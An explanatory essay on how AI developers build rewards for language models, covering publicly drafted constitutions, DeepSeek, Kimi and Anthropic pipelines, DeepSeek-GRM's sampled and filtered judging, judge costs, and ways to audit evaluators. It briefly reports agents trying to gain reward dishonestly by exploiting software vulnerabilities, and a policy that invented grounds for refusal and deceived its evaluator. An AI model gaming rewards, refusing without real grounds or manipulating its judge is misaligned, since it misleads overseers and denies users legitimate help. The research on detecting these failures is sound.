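Developers can also ask the public to write the principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to suggest principles and vote on them. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) describes the group as representative by age, gender, income and geography, and reports that its constitution emphasised objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more than Anthropic's did. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a model trained on the public constitution showed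 less social bias than one trained on the standard constitution. The survey adds that OpenAI funded similar experiments through a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI.

In Coyne's terms, the participants probably act with authority when they choose the principles, and the judge then extends their judgement to individual answers. This gives the public a role even when no person labels anything. The lower bias is welcome, but a representative group would have the same standing if the model had scored slightly worse, so the bias result isn't what would make the constitution legitimate. A sample of Americans has no obvious authority over users in other countries. Even within the United States, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out, principles chosen by most participants would govern the model for people who rejected them.

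Beltoft and colleagues try to keep such disagreements in the text of the constitution. They propose constitutions for national language models, with Denmark as their example, and would mark every provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. An underdetermined provision deliberately leaves a matter open, for example because the law differs between countries. A contested provision has a main wording and at least one minority wording, with a record of who supported each and why. A disagreement counts as contested only if it persists after informed discussion, is shared by a recognisable group and concerns values rather than facts.

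They leave a model's behaviour under a contested provision to its developers. The model could present the range of views, follow the main wording unless a particular deployment selects another, or refer the matter to a person. A prompted judge's instructions would need to specify which applies. If the model is supposed to present several views, a judge given only the main wording would mark it down for doing so.

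Beltoft and colleagues simulated the drafting process to see whether malicious participants could take it over, though they haven't trained a model this way. 1,000 citizens propose and challenge provisions, and a committee of 50 decides. Half the committee members are developers, all assumed to be honest, and the rest are randomly chosen citizens. When malicious citizens tried to insert harmful provisions, at least 90% of the final provisions were harmless in nearly every run, as long as no more than 55% of citizens were malicious. When they instead flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, the limit was 80%.

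Much of this protection comes from the developers' seats. An honest member wrongly votes for a harmful provision 15% of the time, and a malicious one votes for it 95% of the time. If developers held three quarters of the seats and every citizen were malicious, a harmful provision would get about 35% of the votes on average. With no developers, it would get 95%. Citizens were involved to give the public power, and Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that giving developers more seats reduces that power.

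The simulation also gives every provision a hidden label marking it as truly harmful or not, which treats the committee as a source of evidence, with members who are usually right. But the case for public drafting is strongest where people disagree about what counts as harmful, and in those cases the simulation has no correct label to assign. The simulation does show a backlog problem that doesn't depend on the labels. The committee could handle 20 items per round, and new proposals alone used up that capacity. Even with no malicious citizens, an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end.

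## How do developers combine the two?

No matter who chooses the standard, developers have to turn it into rewards for a very large number of answers. Developers who publish their methods generally use programs to score whatever a program can check. For everything else, some have replaced the conventional reward model with a generative one, which they train as a judge and then guide with a written rubric.

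### Pipelines since 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models' weights, put most of the effort in its latest pipeline into building tasks that come with their own scoring, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). For programming, one agent designs a task and its evaluation points, a second builds the environment, and several others attempt the task. An inspection agent then checks the attempts for errors, mismatches between the task description and the evaluation points, and ways to cheat. If it finds problems, a repair agent fixes them and the task is checked again. Language models therefore evaluate the scoring system that is used to judge the policy.

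People contribute to DeepSeek's pipeline mainly by using the model. Employees and outside partners volunteer records of their work with it, and the company turns the failures into new tasks. In describing this pipeline, DeepSeek doesn't name a scorer for open-ended answers or mention human preference labels. It often saw agents try to obtain reward dishonestly even on checkable tasks, in some cases by exploiting recently disclosed software vulnerabilities.

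*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on the previous generation, explains how the company scores open-ended answers. DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models, paired training requests with rubrics, and used the model being trained as the generative reward model. Reinforcement learning improved the model's judging as well as its answers. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for different domains, then trained the released model to match the token probabilities of more than ten of them, so it acquired their standards indirectly.

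The company claims this approach scores answers robustly with only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". It doesn't say how many annotations it used, what the annotators judged or who wrote the rubrics, and it doesn't compare the approach with a conventional reward model alongside the claim. Using one model as both policy and judge should help the judge stay accurate as the policy's answers change. But the judge will probably share the policy's blind spots, which makes the few human labels more important.

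Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, makes the Kimi models. Kimi (2026) announced the 2.8-trillion-parameter K3 in July but left the training details to a technical report. For an earlier model, *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes rule-based rewards for tasks with verifiable solutions and generative reward models for general requests. Moonshot also used the generative models alongside verified rewards, for example with coding and search agents, to assess qualities such as relevance, level of detail and appearance. It used several alternative rubrics to make the scoring harder to exploit. Moonshot used human annotation in preparing the data for supervised fine-tuning. It calls its criteria internal, and its account of the rewards doesn't explain how it trained the generative models or whether people labelled answers for them.

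More is known about an earlier Kimi judge. According to an online summary of *Kimi K2*, Moonshot's 2025 report, the company first fine-tuned the model as a critic on public and in-house preference data. The critic then ranked the policy's answers by comparing pairs against several rubrics, some annotated by people. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the critic on the policy's attempts at tasks with verifiable answers. This ties the critic's training to results that can be checked, but the benefit may not carry over to matters like tone. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on mathematics did little better than chance on chat and code.

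Anthropic describes more generally how it uses Claude's constitution, which it replaced in January 2026. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the new text favours reasoning from principles over rigid rules but keeps some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude uses the document to write synthetic training data for future versions, including conversations in which the constitution might matter, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses.

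A model guided by the constitution therefore supplies both examples to imitate and preference labels. Anthropic doesn't specify in that passage whether the rankings train a reward model or where human labels enter. Anthropic had both a production reward model and production-grade human labels in 2025, because Wen and colleagues used them in their experiment with Claude 4. In separate research, Anthropic trained a base model on synthetic documents, including some about who Claude is, and then on a small set of chat transcripts. That method teaches the model a standard through ordinary training text, without a scorer.

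OpenAI had earlier used a reasoning judge in safety training, in a method called deliberative alignment. Liu and colleagues, whose own policy learned to invent grounds for refusal, cite Guan and colleagues' 2024 paper on the method as a successful use of such judges. Developers also still use conventional reward models. Nvidia's 2025 report, *Nemotron-Cascade*, describes one trained on human comparisons.

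### DeepSeek-GRM, step by step

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how one generative reward model, DeepSeek-GRM, reaches a score, a step these reports say little about. The team, from DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, built the model from Google's Gemma 2 27B.

The model receives a request and any number of answers. It first writes principles suited to that request, then criticises each answer under those principles, and finally gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The developers repeat this several times with some randomness, shuffling the answers each time to counter order bias, and add up the scores:

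S*ᵢ = Σ Sᵢⱼ, for samples j from 1 to k

Here Sᵢⱼ is the score that answer i gets in sample j. Each sample may use different principles, so the total reflects several views of what matters. The total can also take more values than a single score, since four samples give totals from 4 to 40.

Some samples will contain poor principles or mistaken criticism. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta reward model, to predict whether a sample's principles and critique lead to the correct verdict. It is a conventional reward model with a scalar head, but it scores judgements instead of answers. The system keeps the half of the samples that the meta reward model rates highest and adds up the scores those samples gave each answer.

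In an invented example, DeepSeek-GRM judges the earlier answers about South Africa's president four times.

| Sample | Main principle | Ramaphosa answer | Zuma answer | Kept by the meta reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accuracy | 7 | 6 | Yes |
| 2 | Brevity | 4 | 9 | No |
| 3 | Accuracy and caution | 8 | 5 | Yes |
| 4 | Directness | 5 | 8 | No |
| Total, all samples | | 24 | 28 | |
| Total, kept samples | | 15 | 11 | |

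Adding up all four samples favours the wrong answer, because in two of them a short or direct reply counted for more than a correct one. With the filter, the result favours the correct answer instead.

A preliminary test suggested that the model would need training to write useful principles. On hard chat comparisons, GPT-4o was right 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with principles it wrote. When the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct scores, accuracy rose to 77.8%. The improvement showed that better principles could help, but a judge couldn't use that filter on a new case because it requires knowing the right answer.

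Training had two stages. In the first, the researchers sampled judgements of labelled answers, discarded those with the wrong verdict, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. They also left out requests the model always judged correctly, since these were too easy. For some samples, they revealed the better answer in the prompt, but the model then sometimes took shortcuts in its critique. In the second stage, which used reinforcement learning, the model received a reward of 1 if it gave the highest score to the answer labelled best, and −1 otherwise.

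DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles, but preference labels determine which ones training reinforces. The reward depends only on the verdict, so a poor critique that leads to the right answer is rewarded as much as a sound one. Chen and colleagues found that this kind of reward increased the share of correct verdicts reached without the right evidence. *EnGRICH* (2026) addresses this problem with human-written critiques. A rubric model learns criteria from these critiques and extends them to data that has only verdicts. Training then rewards the judge for covering the individual points as well as for the verdict. This improved results on all seven reward-model benchmarks in the paper, with both base models.

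The table compares DeepSeek-GRM with other scorers. PPE is the benchmark from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, and its correctness part covers verifiable tasks. RMB is another general benchmark for reward models.

| Scorer | Type | RewardBench | PPE, preferences | PPE, correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | Generative reward model | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
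| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 samples, filtered | Generative, with a scalar filter | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| DeepSeek-BTRM, also from Gemma 2 27B | Conventional reward model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Conventional reward model | 92.0 | 59.3 | 60.8 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |

The fairest comparison for DeepSeek-GRM is DeepSeek-BTRM, which has the same base model and, as far as the formats allowed, the same training data. DeepSeek-BTRM beat DeepSeek-GRM on both parts of PPE, even when DeepSeek-GRM used 32 filtered samples, but scored 12.4 points lower on RMB. The generative format gave more even results across benchmarks. GPT-4o, which had no special training as a judge, had a slightly higher average score than DeepSeek-GRM with one judgement.

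How much pooling helps depends on the baseline. A single random sample averaged 67.9, two points below the 69.9 that the model reached when it always chose the likeliest next token. Adding up eight samples raised the average to 70.6, and 32 raised it to only 71.0. The filter raised these averages to 72.0 and 72.8, so adding it to eight samples helped more than adding another 24 samples. The principles also mattered, since a version that didn't write them averaged 67.5 with one judgement.

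Liu, Wang and colleagues left training a policy with DeepSeek-GRM to future work. In *RewardBench 2*, benchmark scores barely predicted the results of reinforcement learning, so a lead of one or two points here may not produce a better assistant. DeepSeek later used a generative reward model in its V4 pipeline, but its description of that model doesn't mention pooling samples or a meta reward model.

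### What the judgements cost

Human labels are expensive, but a developer pays for them only once. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a language model could label a pair for less than a tenth of what a human label costs. After training, a conventional reward model takes little compute to run, because it processes each answer once and outputs one number. A reasoning judge must generate reasoning about every answer, and generating tokens one at a time takes far longer than processing existing ones.

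Liu and colleagues found that running a reasoning judge can take at least as much computation as training the policy. Their policies could generate up to 2,048 tokens per answer, and the judges could generate up to 4,096 tokens to assess it. They used 32 Nvidia A100 processors to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or 3,840 processor-hours for each. By their figures, training a reasoning judge took roughly 800 to 1,500 processor-hours, so using the judge for a single policy run took at least two and a half times as much computation as training it. They limited reasoning judges to 8 billion parameters because of the computation required, while judges without reasoning went up to 14 billion.

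A low price per judgement can still add up to a large bill. The judge scored at least 1,024 answers at each step of the run, or at least 1.2 million in total. If each judgement cost a tenth as much as a human label, scoring them all would cost as much as about 120,000 human labels, more than the 77,000 or so pairs in the Skywork preference data. The comparison is rough, because prices have changed since 2023 and Lee and colleagues' judge labelled pairs rather than scoring single answers. But direct scoring may not be cheaper than a reward model trained on human labels, especially if the developer reuses the reward model in several runs.

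Pooling samples multiplies the computation again. To score eight answers to a request, a conventional reward model makes eight quick passes. DeepSeek-GRM can criticise all eight in one output, but with 32 samples it generates 32 such outputs, and the meta reward model must then score each one.

Developers can reduce these costs by having the judge label a fixed dataset once and training a cheaper reward model on the labels, or by sending the judge only the pairs on which the reward model is uncertain, as Xu and colleagues did. Neither approach fixes the reward model's own weaknesses.

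### Checking a hybrid

When a hybrid system gives a bad reward, the fault may be in the labels, the rubric, the judge or the way the system combines their outputs. A developer needs evidence from outside the system to find the fault.

The most direct evidence is a set of human labels that nobody has used to train the judge or choose its prompt. Lee and colleagues turned each of the judge's probabilities into a winner and counted how often people had picked the same one. If the judge agrees with a share p of n labels, the 95% margin of error is about:

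1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

When a judge agrees with 75% of the labels, the margin of error is 4.2 percentage points with 400 labels and 1.5 with 3,000. A few hundred labels are therefore enough to detect a judge that has stopped working, but too few to tell which of two good prompts is better.

The labels also have to cover the policy's current outputs. A developer can ask people to compare answers from the latest checkpoint with answers from an earlier one, without telling them which is which. If the reward has gone up but people no longer prefer the newer answers, training has probably gone too far. Similarly, whenever a new run reuses one of DeepSeek's automatically built tasks, the company treats the new attempts as further evidence about the task's quality.

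A second evaluator that plays no part in training can test far more answers than people can, but it is useful only if its mistakes differ from those of the evaluator used in training. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-120B partly because a Qwen evaluator might have been biased. Their Llama policy still deceived it, even though its prompt had included a rule against manipulation from the start. Choosing an evaluator from another model family was evidently not enough, particularly because the judges were trained on its scores. A conventional reward model trained on separate human labels might be a better check on a reasoning judge, since the two kinds of scorer did well on different benchmarks in the DeepSeek-GRM results.

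Developers can also use disagreements between two evaluators to decide which pairs of answers people should label. Suppose each evaluator picks the better of two answers 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 32% of pairs and are both wrong on 4%. People who label only the disagreements will then see eight in nine of the pairs on which at least one evaluator is wrong. But if the evaluators always make the same mistakes, they never disagree, and people will see none of the 20% of pairs that both get wrong. People therefore also need to label a random sample of the pairs on which the evaluators agree.

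The right fix depends on why the evaluators disagreed. If one of them got a fact wrong, the judge may need access to a source. If they interpreted a criterion differently, the rubric needs clearer wording. If the auditors disagree about which answer is better, the developer has to decide whose judgement counts before changing anything. Auditors should also read some of the answers that every evaluator scored very highly, which is how Liu and colleagues discovered the invented refusals.
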